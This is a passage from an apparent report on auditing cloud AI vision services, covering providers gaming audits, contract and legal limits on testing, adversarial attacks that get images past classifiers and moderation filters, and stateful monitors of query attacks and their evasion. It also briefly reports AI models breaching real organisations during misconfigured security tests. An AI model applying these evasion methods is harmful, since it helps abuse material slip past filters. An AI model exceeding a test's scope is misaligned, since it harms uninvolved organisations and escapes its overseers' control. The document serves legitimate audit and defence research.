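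Godinot and colleagues cite a case from outside machine learning. According to a 2025 Reuters report, Meta tracked the searches that Japanese regulators made in its public ad library, ran the same searches, and deleted the scam ads it found. As a result, the regulators saw fewer scam ads than Meta's users did.

An auditor can set a trap by including some queries whose normal answers they already know, perhaps because they asked them earlier as an ordinary customer. If the provider changes m of n answers and can't tell which k queries are traps, the chance of catching it is

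1 − (1 − m/n)ᵏ

With 20 traps among 400 queries, the chance that at least one changed answer is a trap is about 10% if the provider changes two answers and 64% if it changes 20. Godinot and colleagues therefore try to force a cheating provider to change more answers. In their protocol, the provider has to answer a much larger set of queries. The auditor then retrieves some of the answers with a cryptographic method that hides which ones were taken, so the provider can't concentrate its changes on those. The provider has to take part, so the method suits a regulator that can require it to.

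Without such cooperation, the tester is in a weak position. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) proves that if an auditor's only channel is one the provider knows is for audits, the auditor cannot detect any manipulation that meets the required threshold. The results then describe the interface and are not reliable evidence about the platform. Sending the same queries again later helps a little. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024) points out that a provider that has switched models must keep giving its old answers to those queries or the auditor will notice, but it can change its answers to all other queries.

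Carefully designed test images can make tampering harder to detect. In *The Fingerprinting Paradox*, Hoque, Riya and colleagues (2026) studied images that model owners use to check whether a hosting company has tampered with their classifier. The most useful images change label at the slightest tampering, but that sensitivity also sets them apart from normal photographs. A dishonest host can learn to spot them and answer them with an untouched copy of the model. When the host knew which method had produced the images, all five methods they tested needed more queries to detect tampering than ordinary photographs would have.

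Technical guarantees also depend on the provider. *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (2026) describes a method in which the provider commits to a record of the model's internal activity for each answer before learning which answers will be checked. Cryptographic proofs can show that a particular model produced a particular answer, but Gao and colleagues cite a system that took 41 minutes to prove a single prediction by MobileNet, a small image classifier.

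### The case for outside tests, and for more access

Despite these gaps, outside tests measure what customers receive after all the resizing, filtering and thresholds, and inspecting the model cannot replace that. Testers can also reveal a problem without anyone's permission, although the provider's terms may forbid the tests. Gao's team found its eleven deviating services this way, and the ACLU started a national argument with a test that cost about as much as a meal. Providers do respond to such findings. Dooley and colleagues note that after an earlier outside study found unequal error rates in gender classification, the companies it had named updated their services within a year.

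In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue that an auditor who sees only outputs can't study a system's components separately, may miss failures that a stronger search would find, and learns little about how to fix them. They ask for white-box access to the weights, gradients and the model's internal activity, which lets the auditor run stronger attacks and retrain the model to see what it can be made to do. They also ask for what they call outside-the-box access, which covers the code, training data, deployment details and the results of the company's own tests. To protect trade secrets, they suggest safeguards such as secure on-site work and interfaces that let auditors run calculations on the weights without copying them.

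Information about how a cloud vision service is deployed would probably help an auditor more than the model's weights. A version history would date each model change, which HAPI could only place between two rounds of queries, and a list of filters would explain a suspiciously good result on noisy images. Gradients would make attacks faster and more thorough, but the auditor would still need proof that the model they were given is the one customers use.

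The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) works between these extremes. Developers of face recognition send it their software in compiled form, and NIST runs it on its own computers with images that the developers don't have. NIST doesn't need to read the source code, so developers can keep it secret. They can't replace the software halfway through a test, or recognise the queries and route them to a better model, and NIST tests every entrant on the same images. According to Dooley and colleagues, these evaluations have covered robustness since the early 2000s and differences between demographic groups since 2019.

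Independent testing of submitted software is hard to apply to a cloud service. In 2019, Amazon said that Rekognition can't be "downloaded" for testing outside AWS because it combines several models with the company's own storage and search systems. Amazon offered to work with NIST on tests of the live interface instead, but a provider could then give the tester's requests special treatment. A provider that does submit software could also submit a different version from the one it sells. A buyer could check for this by having an independent laboratory run the same confidential images through both the submitted software and an ordinary customer account, then apply McNemar's test to the answers that differ.

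## Who may test a service: contracts, law and consent

A laboratory that tests a cloud vision service through an ordinary customer account must accept the same contract as every other customer. Whether it may run the test and what it may publish depend largely on whose account it uses and whether the provider has agreed.

### Tests that the provider commissions

A provider that hires a tester can waive its terms for the test. Its permission also removes most of the risk under computer crime law, where liability generally depends on whether the computer's owner authorised the access. In return, the provider usually controls what the tester publishes, so customers may never learn of a bad result.

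A company can authorize tests only on systems it owns. Suppose a start-up runs a photo-sharing app and screens uploads with Google's SafeSearch. It can hire a testing company to attack the app, but the filter belongs to Google. Under the terms of Google Cloud, a customer "may itself (but may not permit a third party to)" run benchmark tests. The start-up's own staff could therefore test the filter, but an outside company would probably need its own account or Google's permission.

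If the start-up used Amazon Rekognition, it could hire the outside company, because AWS lets customers "direct or permit any third party" to run benchmarks, subject to the conditions it sets for customers.

### What paying customers may do

AWS and Google Cloud either define benchmarking broadly or leave it undefined, so a test that sends foggy photographs and counts the errors should qualify as benchmarking. The table compares the AWS terms of May 2026 with the Google Cloud terms of July 2026.

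| | AWS | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Running a benchmark | Allowed | Allowed, but only by the customer itself |
| Publishing the results | Allowed with all the information needed to repeat the test | Same |
| Rights the provider gets in return | It may test the customer's products and publish the results | Same, for publicly available products, if the customer publishes |
| Testing for a very large cloud company | No special rule in the benchmark clause | Needs Google's written consent |
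| Using the answers to train a model | Generally forbidden if that is the express purpose | Generally forbidden if the model is similar to Google's |
| Extracting the model | Forbidden | Forbidden |

The publication rule makes tests easier to repeat, since many studies in this field leave out settings that another team would need. It could cause problems for a tester whose photographs come from a dataset with a restrictive licence. Naming the dataset and listing the selected files might be enough, but neither contract defines "all necessary information". AWS also requires customers to send it the information directly and, read literally, its clause applies even to tests that the customer never publishes.

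Microsoft's terms for Azure, its cloud platform, treat competitors similarly. A company that sells a rival service may use Azure only if it waives any limits on benchmark testing in its own terms. Microsoft also forbids customers from using its generative AI services to discover the underlying components of the models. A tester may be unable to access face identification and verification at all, because Microsoft offers these functions only to customers it has approved.

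In its *Sharing & Publication Policy*, OpenAI has long welcomed research publications about its API. Its terms of use forbid reverse engineering, using outputs to develop competing models, and bypassing protective measures. The last rule is hard to apply to a test of image moderation. If a tester inverts an unsafe picture and the moderation service scores it as safe, the tester has found a way past a filter but has not posted the picture or obtained anything harmful from OpenAI. A user who inverted a picture to get a forbidden answer from a general model would have a weaker case for having followed the rule.

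### Benchmark or security test

Providers usually have separate rules for security testing, and an adversarial test could fall under either set. According to AWS's *Vulnerability Reporting*, customers may run security assessments of their own AWS infrastructure without prior approval, for services on a published list. For example, a company can try to break into a server it rents, but this policy doesn't permit it to attack the systems that AWS runs for everyone. AWS refuses all customer security and penetration tests of Amazon Connect, its call-centre product, because of the risk of damage.

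Microsoft has similar rules for penetration testing (simulated break-ins). Customers don't need approval to test their own Azure resources, but they may not test other customers' systems or try to overload the service.

The AWS clause covers "benchmarks or comparative tests or evaluations". Adding snow to 1,000 photographs and counting wrong labels is plainly an evaluation. An adversarial search also fits the ordinary meaning of "benchmark", since it measures accuracy and uses only the upload function that the customer pays for. However, a provider could reasonably call it a security test, because its purpose is to find inputs that defeat the system. The tester therefore has a good argument, though not a certain one, that the clause covers adversarial searches. Anyone planning thousands of queries per image would do well to ask the provider first.

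Whether a contract allows a test depends as much on the method as on what the test is called. A customer who trained a surrogate model on the service's answers today, as Goodman and colleagues did, would risk breaching the AWS rule against generating content "for the express purpose of training an AI model". Building adversarial images on models that anyone can download avoids this problem, because the tester doesn't train anything on the service's answers.

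A query search is harder to classify. It measures how the score changes as one picture is altered, which is far from enough to recover the model. But thousands of nearly identical uploads could look like an attempt to extract the model, and Google Cloud may suspend or end a customer's use of an AI service "based on any suspected violation" of its ban on reverse engineering.

The same power applies to suspected use of the service to develop a competing product. A tester at a company that sells its own image filter would therefore need to be careful about how the company uses the results. Using Google's answers to correct the company's own model is more likely to raise that suspicion than publishing a comparison.

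### Previews, resellers and changing terms

Providers set stricter rules for features they have not fully released. Customers of an AWS preview may use their test observations only for internal evaluation. AWS owns those observations and treats them as confidential, so under the standard terms a customer who finds that a preview face detector fails in dim light can't publish the finding. Google advises customers not to send personal data to such features unless it has told them otherwise. Following that advice rules out most tests with photographs of real people.

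Providers can also ban customers from publishing any benchmark results for individual products. Google Cloud does this for two network security products, but the ban does not cover its image services.

A tester who reaches a general model through a cloud marketplace may have to comply with two companies' rules. Third-party models on Amazon Bedrock, AWS's model-hosting service, come with additional terms. Customers who use the Claude Platform on AWS accept Anthropic's terms and usage policy. So the benchmark clause in the AWS contract may not fully determine what a tester can do with another company's model.

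All these rules can change quickly. Google lists ten versions of its service terms dated between January and mid-July 2026. A team that repeats a test every month should save a copy of the terms with each set of results, since a test allowed in January may not be allowed in June.

### Opening an account in order to test

The ACLU needed no special access to test Rekognition, and most academic testers are in the same position. Opening an account makes them customers, with the same right to run benchmarks as a company that uses the service every day.

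AWS requires accurate and complete registration information, so an auditor who invents a company to avoid special treatment breaches the contract. This is unfortunate, because using an account the provider doesn't recognise is one of the few ways to guard against a provider that behaves better for auditors. A researcher can sometimes avoid this problem by registering truthfully as an individual without announcing a test, or by asking an existing customer to send the images. Under Google's terms, a customer who agrees to send the images could count as permitting a third party to test.

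Breaking such a rule used to carry a more serious legal risk in the United States. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, makes it a crime to access a computer "without authorization" or to exceed authorised access. Prosecutors and companies argued that someone who broke a website's terms exceeded authorised access.

The Supreme Court largely rejected that theory in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a Georgia police sergeant, had searched a licence-plate database for money. He was allowed to use the database, but only for police work. The Court ruled 6–3 that he had not broken the CFAA, because the law covers people who enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, not those who misuse information they are entitled to obtain. The majority warned that a broader reading could make an employee a criminal for reading the news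 on a work computer.

The Court compared access to a gate that is either up or down. For a tester with a valid API key, the gate is up. An adversarial image doesn't open a closed part of the provider's system, and it returns the kind of answer the provider sells to every customer. The ruling therefore gives such testers a strong defence, but the Court left open whether a contract can close the gate or only a technical barrier can.

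A federal district court had already considered research of this kind in *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020). Two computer scientists at Northeastern University, Christo Wilson and Alan Mislove, wanted to create fake profiles of job seekers and employers to check whether hiring websites discriminated. This would have broken the sites' terms. The judge decided that doing so would not be a crime under the CFAA and therefore dismissed the case as moot. The reasoning supports an auditor who uses an invented identity, but other courts don't have to follow it.

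In May 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. To qualify, a researcher must be looking for or correcting a security flaw, must try to avoid harm, and must use the findings mainly to make that type of product or its users safer. An attack on a moderation filter could easily meet this definition. A study of how well a face detector works in fog, or for people of different ages, less clearly meets it because the study may not concern security, but prosecutors are also much less likely to be interested in such a study.

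The policy binds only federal prosecutors. It does not protect anyone against state charges or a civil lawsuit, and the department can withdraw it.

The legal risk is greatest after the provider has told a tester to stop. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court held that a company broke the CFAA when it kept collecting data from Facebook after receiving a cease-and-desist letter. A tester who opens a second account to keep testing after a ban is in a similar position, and *Van Buren* may not protect them.

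### Lawsuits and account bans

A test that is not a crime can still breach a contract. The provider can then sue for its losses, but these are likely to be small when the tester has paid for every call. Even so, the cost of defending a lawsuit can be a serious threat to a small research group. In 2023 the social network X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, partly over how it had collected data for reports critical of the platform. After months of litigation, a federal judge dismissed the case in March 2024 and wrote that X was punishing the group for its speech.

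Banning an account costs a provider less than suing and doesn't require going to court. In August 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising with data from volunteers. The damage to a cloud customer depends on what else runs on the account. An academic who loses access to an image API loses a study, while a company whose app depends on that API may lose its product. Such companies have the most to gain from testing the API, but the risk of a ban makes them more cautious about doing so.

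### Copyright law and UK reform

US copyright law adds a smaller risk. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works, including software. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the US Copyright Office.

In the round that ended in October 2024, researchers asked for an exemption to study bias and other harmful behaviour in generative AI. The Justice Department's computer crime section supported the idea of protecting such research, but the Register recommended against the exemption. The main obstacles, the Register reasoned, were the companies' control over accounts and their limits on use, which the copyright rule did not cause and an exemption could not remove.

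This refusal matters less for people who test cloud vision services than it might seem, because sending an unusual image through an API that the tester pays for is unlikely to count as bypassing a digital lock. An existing exemption for security research offers little help, because work on someone else's computer system requires authorisation from its owner or operator.

The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 also makes unauthorised access a crime, and the original law has no defence for researchers acting in the public interest. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was looking at a legal defence for people who find and report vulnerabilities, provided they follow certain safeguards. Such a defence would matter most to people who probe systems without an account. A customer who sends images through a paid interface already has permission to use it, though it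 is debatable whether that permission covers an attack.

### A safe harbour for researchers

A safe harbour is a promise not to sue, prosecute or ban testers who keep to stated rules. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed one for generative AI in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024). They argued that company terms meant to stop misuse also discourage independent safety research, and that companies choose their own critics when they invite selected researchers to test their models.

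Longpre and colleagues propose that companies give researchers legal and technical protection. A company would promise not to take legal action over good-faith research that follows its rules for reporting flaws, and it would protect researchers' accounts from suspension. They suggest that an independent body, such as a university, could vet researchers so that the company doesn't decide who may study it. At a minimum, they want companies to explain suspensions and offer a fair appeal.

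A provider may object that it can't tell a researcher from an attacker from the queries alone, since both send altered pornography to a moderation filter and keep the versions that get through. An attacker who is caught could also claim to be a researcher. The legal promise deals with this fairly well, because it protects only people who followed the rules, and the provider can still sue everyone else. The technical promise is more difficult, because an attacker gets more time if the provider must leave a suspicious account open until someone has reviewed it.

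Registering researchers in advance would solve much of that problem, but it would also tell the provider who is testing it. This may not matter much for a test of whether a filter can be beaten, but it matters more for an audit of whether customers get the model they pay for. As a compromise, the independent body could hold the list of researchers and reveal a name only if the provider moves to suspend that researcher's account.

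Adoption has been limited. OpenAI responded to an early draft of the proposal by extending its existing promise to cover research on model vulnerabilities and academic research on model safety. Longpre and colleagues welcomed the extension but found its scope somewhat unclear. Cohere, a Canadian developer of language models, permitted stress tests and adversarial attacks on its API if researchers reported what they found, but it made no explicit legal promise.

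In January 2026 HackerOne, a company that runs flaw-reporting programmes for other firms, published a standard safe harbour for good-faith AI research. A company that adopts it agrees to treat such research as authorised, not to take legal action over it, and to make limited exceptions to its terms of service. The safe harbour covers only systems the company controls, so the start-up that relies on SafeSearch could not use it to authorise a test of Google's model.

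AWS also uses HackerOne to receive reports of security flaws in its cloud services. This reporting channel does not by itself give anyone permission to look for flaws, and a tester who measures how often a filter passes inverted photographs may not consider the result a security flaw. The AWS and Google benchmark clauses probably protect ordinary robustness tests better than most safe harbours do, because they grant permission in the contract itself, but they do not guarantee that a tester's account will stay open.

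### Tests that a regulator compels

A regulator may be able to demand access that a provider would refuse a customer. Article 92 of the European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, when the documents it has obtained are not enough to judge whether the provider complies with the law. The Commission can also evaluate the most capable of these models to investigate risks that could affect the whole EU.

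The European Commission can request access to a general-purpose model through an API or by other technical means, including the source code, and can appoint independent experts to evaluate it. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers began to apply on 2 August 2026.

Article 92 would cover a general multimodal model that describes photographs, but probably not a specialised face detector or a service that only labels objects, however many customers use them. If the provider sets up a separate interface for the Commission's experts, the experts would also need to run some of the same images through an ordinary account to check that customers get the same answers.

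Article 15 requires AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to keep it throughout their use. Providers must make these systems as resilient as possible to errors and faults. The Act also lists adversarial examples among the attacks that providers should address where appropriate, but it sets no failure rate or perturbation budget.

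Systems that identify people remotely from their faces are generally high-risk, but ordinary moderation filters are not listed as such. Article 15 also gives customers and researchers no right to run tests. National authorities check compliance and can demand documents, datasets and, under stricter conditions, source code.

The EU postponed these duties in 2026 through an amending law that entered into force on 27 July, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026). High-risk systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses, which includes biometrics, now have until 2 December 2027 to comply. AI built into regulated products, such as machinery, has until 2 August 2028. Testers who want to compare robustness figures published under Article 15 for face identification services will therefore have to wait.

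Other laws apply to moderation filters indirectly, by regulating the platforms that use them. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The UK's Online Safety Act lets the regulator, Ofcom, require a platform to show how its systems work, including by running tests. These powers cover a platform's whole process for removing harmful images, including the human review that a test of the API leaves out.

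### The people in the test images

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a tester needs a legal basis to send a photograph of an identifiable person to a cloud company, even if the provider has permitted the test. Such a photograph is personal data even if anyone can find it online. The legal basis can be the person's consent, but it may also be a legitimate interest, such as finding out whether a face detector works equally well for everyone. Relying on a legitimate interest requires weighing the benefit of the test against the interests of the people pictured.

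Stricter rules apply when software processes a face to identify a particular person. This includes the ACLU's search for members of Congress among arrest photos, but usually not counting the faces in a foggy street scene. Pictures that reveal something about a person's sex life or health also get extra protection, which matters for tests of moderation filters.

Cloud contracts place most of this responsibility on the tester. AWS makes customers responsible for obtaining "any required consent of individuals appearing in any images or videos". Because the clause covers only "required" consent, the law determines when customers need it. Customers who use Rekognition's face functions also instruct AWS to turn the faces into vectors, which are lists of numbers that describe them. Under the contract, the customer is the owner and controller of those vectors, and AWS processes them on the customer's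 behalf.

Testing a service on images of people's faces could violate Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA), which generally requires a private company to get a person's written permission before collecting a scan of their face geometry. A photograph alone does not count as a scan, but information computed from it may. People can sue for $1,000 over a negligent violation and $5,000 over an intentional or reckless one. AWS's *Biometric Notice and Consent Terms* add conditions for customers whose use of Rekognition is subject to such laws.

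Two lawsuits show that organizations can be sued for using face photographs that someone else collected. IBM released about a million face photographs from the photo-sharing site Flickr to help researchers make face recognition fairer. Microsoft and Amazon obtained copies, and Illinois residents who appeared in them sued both companies under BIPA. In 2022 a federal judge ruled for the companies because too little of the relevant conduct had taken place in Illinois. He did not decide whether using the photographs without permission was acceptable. A court might rule differently on a laboratory in Chicago that sent the same photographs to a face service.

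The tester also has to find out how each provider stores and uses the images, because the terms differ. AWS may store images sent to Rekognition and use them to improve the service unless the customer opts out, and it may keep them in a different region from the one the customer chose. It does not use face vectors to improve the service without written instructions. Google Cloud promises not to train models on customers' data without their permission or instruction.

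Opting out before the first upload also protects the test's validity. If a provider uses the images to improve its model, the service might later do better on those images without doing better on any others. A team that resends the same set every month could then mistake this gain for an improvement in robustness.

Testers can avoid many of these problems by using images of people who have agreed to take part, like the paid actors in the Casual Conversations videos. Such collections cost more than photographs from the internet and usually show fewer kinds of scene. Computer-generated faces need no one's consent, but a detector may handle them differently from real ones, so testers would have to check the results against at least a small set of real photographs.

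Valid consent is especially hard to establish for pornography. A person who agreed to appear in a film may not have agreed to let a study use a still from it, and a large collection from the internet may include pictures that were posted without the knowledge of the people in them. The study by Alecci and colleagues gives customers useful information about the filters, but the people pictured had no realistic chance to object.

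### Images that outside testers cannot use

Outside testers can't use images of child sexual abuse. US federal law makes it a crime to possess or send them and has no general exception for research. UK law also makes it a crime to possess, share or make such images, and "making" can include downloading a copy. The law allows narrow defences, for example for work to detect crime, but none gives an academic laboratory a general right to assemble a test set. A provider's consent would not make such a test legal.

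An attempt would probably also lead to a report to the authorities, since the provider's systems would record the upload but not the reason for it. AWS tells Bedrock customers that it may report apparent child sexual abuse material to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children.

Even a careful tester can acquire such images by accident. 404 Media reported in December 2025 that Google had suspended the account of Mark Russo, an app developer who uploaded a public dataset called NudeNet to its storage service. He wanted to use it to test software that detects nude images. After he alerted the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, it confirmed that the dataset contained abuse material. Google later restored his account and acknowledged that it should have recognised in its review that the upload was not malicious. Anyone who tests moderation filters with a large pornography dataset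 runs the same risk, because no one can check half a million images by hand.

As a result, published robustness rates for moderation filters don't cover some of the most harmful material that platforms have to stop. A filter that catches 99% of altered adult pornography may do much better or much worse on abuse images, and outsiders can't find out which. A body that may lawfully hold the images could follow NIST's arrangement for face recognition, running the provider's software on its own computers and publishing only the rates.

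In November 2025 the UK government proposed changes to its Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers authorise AI developers and child-protection organisations, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, to test AI models for abuse material. The government was mainly concerned about models that generate images. Developers could not safely check whether a model would produce illegal pictures, because a successful test would create one.

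The scheme as announced would change little for tests of cloud vision services. Ordinary customers and universities would still have no permission, and checking whether a model can create an illegal image is different from sending existing images to a filter to see which ones it misses. An authorised organisation might be able to do both if the detailed rules allowed it, but it would still need a secure way to run the test and a provider willing to receive the images or hand over its software.

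## Misuse, rival testers and the publication of flaws

Cloud contracts place extra limits on competitors. Baidu sells image recognition through its own cloud, and in 2019 and 2020 its security laboratory, X-Lab, published attacks on the image classifiers of its rivals Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Clarifai, a smaller American provider.

### Baidu's tests of other companies' services

In *Cloud-based Image Classification Service Is Not Robust To Simple Transformations*, Goodman and Wei (2019) sent the four services 200 photographs from ImageNet, 100 of cats and 100 of other animals. They altered only the cat photographs, by adding one of two kinds of noise, rotating them, or removing some or all of their colour, with four settings for each method. An attack succeeded if the service's top label was no longer "cat". They also blended each cat photograph with an unrelated picture, a method they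 call image fusion.

| | Cats recognised before the attack, out of 100 | Success rate of simple changes | Success rate of image fusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 99 | 54% | 98% |
| Google | 97 | 98% | 98% |
| Microsoft | 58 | 100% | 100% |
| Clarifai | 97 | 98% | 98% |

Goodman and Wei present these rates as proof that every service has some weakness an attacker can exploit almost every time, so they seem to be the highest that any setting achieved. Customers should not take them as the usual effect of noise or rotation. With 100 photographs, Amazon's 54% has a margin of error of about 10 points, so its lead over the others is not due to chance. The researchers suspect that Amazon cleans up images before classifying them.

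Microsoft's service recognised only 58 of the 100 unaltered cat images, and it is unclear whether the other 42 count as successful attacks. This makes no difference if the success rate is 100%, since the service must then have failed to recognise the altered versions of the 58 too. Counting the 42 would inflate any lower rate.

The image fusion results deserve more skepticism. Success rates approached 100% only when the unrelated picture made up most of the blended image, and a service that labels the unrelated picture is arguably working correctly. The researchers judge that people can still see the cat, but they don't report testing this with viewers.

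Goodman (2020), in *Transferability of Adversarial Examples to Attack Cloud-based Image Classifier Service*, used the same photographs for an attack with a surrogate model. The surrogate was ResNet-152, which already knew how to extract features from ImageNet photographs. Goodman retrained only its last layer, on answers from the service under attack, so that it learned to decide whether a picture showed a cat. The attack then looked for a small perturbation δ that gave a high value of

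class loss + β · ‖F(x + δ) − F(x)‖

The class loss is high when the surrogate confidently gives a wrong label. The other term measures how much the perturbation has changed the surrogate's features, F, and β sets the balance between the two terms. Changing the features should help the image transfer, because different classifiers often rely on similar features even if they make their final decisions differently.

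The attack used two queries per photograph, presumably one to collect the service's answer for training and one to submit the altered image. Goodman reports a success rate of "over 90%" in the abstract and "almost 90%" in the conclusion. With 100 cat photographs, these figures may differ by only a few images.

A more serious problem is that the surrogate learned from the same photographs it later helped to attack. In their conference slides, Goodman and colleagues call this the "key point" of the training. The attack might do worse on photographs the surrogate had never seen. The slides also show that an attack built on several standard models succeeded less than half the time against Amazon, Google and Clarifai. But attacks of that kind had become much stronger by 2026.

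Neither paper reports notifying the four companies, and neither includes Baidu's own image classifier. X-Lab could have tested at least one Baidu product, since its Perceptron toolkit connects to Baidu's image censor. Instead, Goodman and Wei tested their defences on a model they had trained to distinguish tench, goldfish, white sharks and cats. The defences raised its accuracy on noisy, rotated or colourless pictures from between 40% and 70% to at least 80%. Sorting pictures into four classes is far easier than labelling any photograph a customer might send, so this is weak evidence that the defences would fix a commercial service.

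The laboratory also had products to promote. The slides invite the audience to try a model-training tool on Baidu's AI website, and in the accompanying paper Goodman and colleagues recommend their own attack software, AdvBox. The results are still decent evidence that the four services had the weaknesses described, because the simple changes are easy for anyone to repeat, but they are no evidence that Baidu's classifier was any better.

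Li and colleagues, most of them at Zhejiang University, had already included Baidu's moderation filters in such a comparison. One of their attacks got 88% of flagged violent images past Baidu's filter but only 8% past Google's. With pornographic images, it got 13% past Baidu's and 59% past Google's. A rival could make either company look better by choosing which of these results to publish. Goodman and Wei cite the study but don't mention Baidu's results. Li's team says it informed the providers, which Baidu's team does not say.

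### How tests look in a provider's logs

A provider can see which account sent an image, when it arrived and what the service returned, but not why someone sent it. Automated attack detection can therefore flag legitimate tests too.

Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, propose using each account's history to detect a query search. A small neural network, E, converts every upload into a list of 256 numbers. The researchers trained it to give similar lists to a picture and to its noisy, rotated or brightened copies. For each new image x, the system finds the 50 most similar earlier uploads from the same account and calculates the average distance to them:

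d(x) = (1/50) Σ ‖E(x) − E(xᵢ)‖

If d(x) falls below a threshold, the system treats the upload as part of an attack and cancels the account. The researchers tested this on CIFAR-10, a dataset of very small images. The Boundary Attack took about 14,700 queries per image and triggered 288 detections on average. It still succeeded every time, but an attacker would have needed a new account after each detection.

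Chen, Carlini and Wagner set the threshold so that the system would flag 0.1% of ordinary training pictures. At that rate, a customer who sent 10,000 similarly varied photographs would trigger about ten false alarms, and could lose their account over a single one. The researchers accept that a real service might need a lower rate.

*Blacklight* compares uploads across all accounts, so opening a new account does not help an attacker. It needs only one close match, instead of 50, to flag an upload, and it usually detected attacks within two to six queries. When the system rejected every flagged upload, the attackers' success rate fell to zero.

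*Blacklight* argues that ordinary uploads are rarely as similar as the queries in an attack. Its evidence includes 2,000 random pairs of ImageNet photographs, in which the two images differed 20 to 380 times as much as consecutive attack queries did. But random ImageNet photographs are unusually varied. Thousands of people may share the same popular picture on one day, and the detector would count each copy as a match. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) likewise warns of false alarms from harmless uploads that happen to be similar.

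Robustness tests are especially likely to set off such alarms. The face detection test by Dooley and colleagues used 76 versions of every photograph, including the original. The system that Chen, Carlini and Wagner propose could record 50 close matches for an account before the tester had finished with the first photograph. Heavy snow or fog might change an image too much for Blacklight to match it, but a tester who sent the clean images twice to check for random variation would trigger it every time. Two laboratories that used the same public dataset on the same day could also set off alarms for each other.

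A customer who uses randomised smoothing has the same problem, because the many noisy copies of each picture could easily look like an attack.

The damage a false alarm does depends on how the provider responds. The Blacklight paper favors rejecting single uploads over banning accounts, because a ban punishes innocent customers more and a determined attacker can open another account. It also considers sending attackers misleading answers but dismisses the idea as too complicated. Misleading answers would be the worst outcome for an honest tester, because the results would look normal. A rejection with its own error code would let the tester count blocked images separately.

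Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, try to reduce false alarms by also examining the service's answers over time. A query search chooses each upload based on earlier answers, so the answers form a pattern. Frames from a security camera don't depend on the service's answers, even when they look similar. Their detector had a false alarm rate of at most 6%, compared with 42% for another detector. It might also avoid flagging a test that uses noise or fog, because the tester prepares all the images in advance. But it could not distinguish an honest query search from a malicious one, since both follow the same procedure. Later work, including that of Lee and colleagues, has shown that attackers can defeat this kind of detection.

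### Copying a model through its answers

A competitor can copy a service's model by sending it a large number of images, recording the replies and training its own model to reproduce them. This saves much of the cost of labelling data. An attacker can also use the copy as a surrogate for building adversarial images without further queries. The surrogate in Baidu's attack was a very limited copy, since it learned only to recognise cats.

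Some methods of copying a model produce the same kind of traffic as a query search. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) explains that these methods repeatedly alter earlier images to find the ones most useful for training the copy, so a detector of similar uploads can catch them. But a copier can also send millions of unrelated photographs, and then the main sign of copying is the volume. Honest tests can be just as large. Dooley and colleagues sent five million images to each service, and those images and the replies would have made a useful training set for a face detector, although nothing suggests that the team used them for that.

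In 2026, providers reported large-scale attempts to copy their models. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Google's threat intelligence group described an attempt to copy the reasoning of its Gemini models using more than 100,000 prompts. Both cases concern general-purpose models rather than specialised image services, and outsiders can't check the logs behind the accusations.

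If Anthropic's figures are right, the average account made fewer than 700 exchanges. A limit of 1,000 per account would have missed most of this activity, but it would stop many robustness tests on their first day. A provider that wants to find copiers has to look for links between accounts, such as shared payment details. An academic team that spreads a test across several accounts could look suspicious because its accounts would be linked too.

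### Safeguards for a testing service

An attacker could misuse a hosted testing service, for example by naming another company's moderation filter as the target and asking for images that get past it. The service can take several precautions against this, but each also makes some legitimate tests harder.

#### Ownership or written permission

The strictest precaution is to test a model only if the client owns it or has the provider's written permission. This rule would stop a client who wants to attack someone else's filter, but it would also give every provider a veto over tests of its models. Amazon, for example, would have had little reason to approve the ACLU's search for members of Congress among arrest photos.

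A veto also distorts the results that customers see. Suppose five providers have failure rates of 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 50%, and the two worst refuse to take part. The published average is then about 12%, while the average for all five is 25%. Customers may draw their own conclusions from the refusals, but only if the testing service discloses them.

A better rule would depend on what the client receives. A test with fog or blur that returns only a failure rate gives an attacker little to use, and many customers may already run such tests under their contracts. A search that produces working adversarial images for a moderation filter is riskier, so requiring permission for it is reasonable. If the provider refuses, an independent body such as a university ethics board could review the request. It could not override the provider's terms, but its approval would help show that the tester had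 acted responsibly.

Permission protects a tester only against claims by the company that gave it. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests run by an outside evaluator (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*). The organisations were not part of the tests, so an agreement between Anthropic and the evaluator could not have authorised the breaches. A tester in that position could face claims from companies with which it has no contract.

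#### Identity checks

A testing service can check a client's name, employer and payment details before accepting a job. This would make it harder for a company to test a competitor through an anonymous client. The service could also require the published report to name whoever paid for it. The service need not refuse rivals, since they often have the expertise and motive to find real flaws.

The checks do little harm to independence if the testing service keeps the client's identity from the provider until publication. A provider that learned the identity earlier could treat that client's images differently. A rule that accepted only universities and large companies would do more harm, because it would exclude journalists and campaign groups, which run the tests that providers may be least likely to commission.

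#### Query caps

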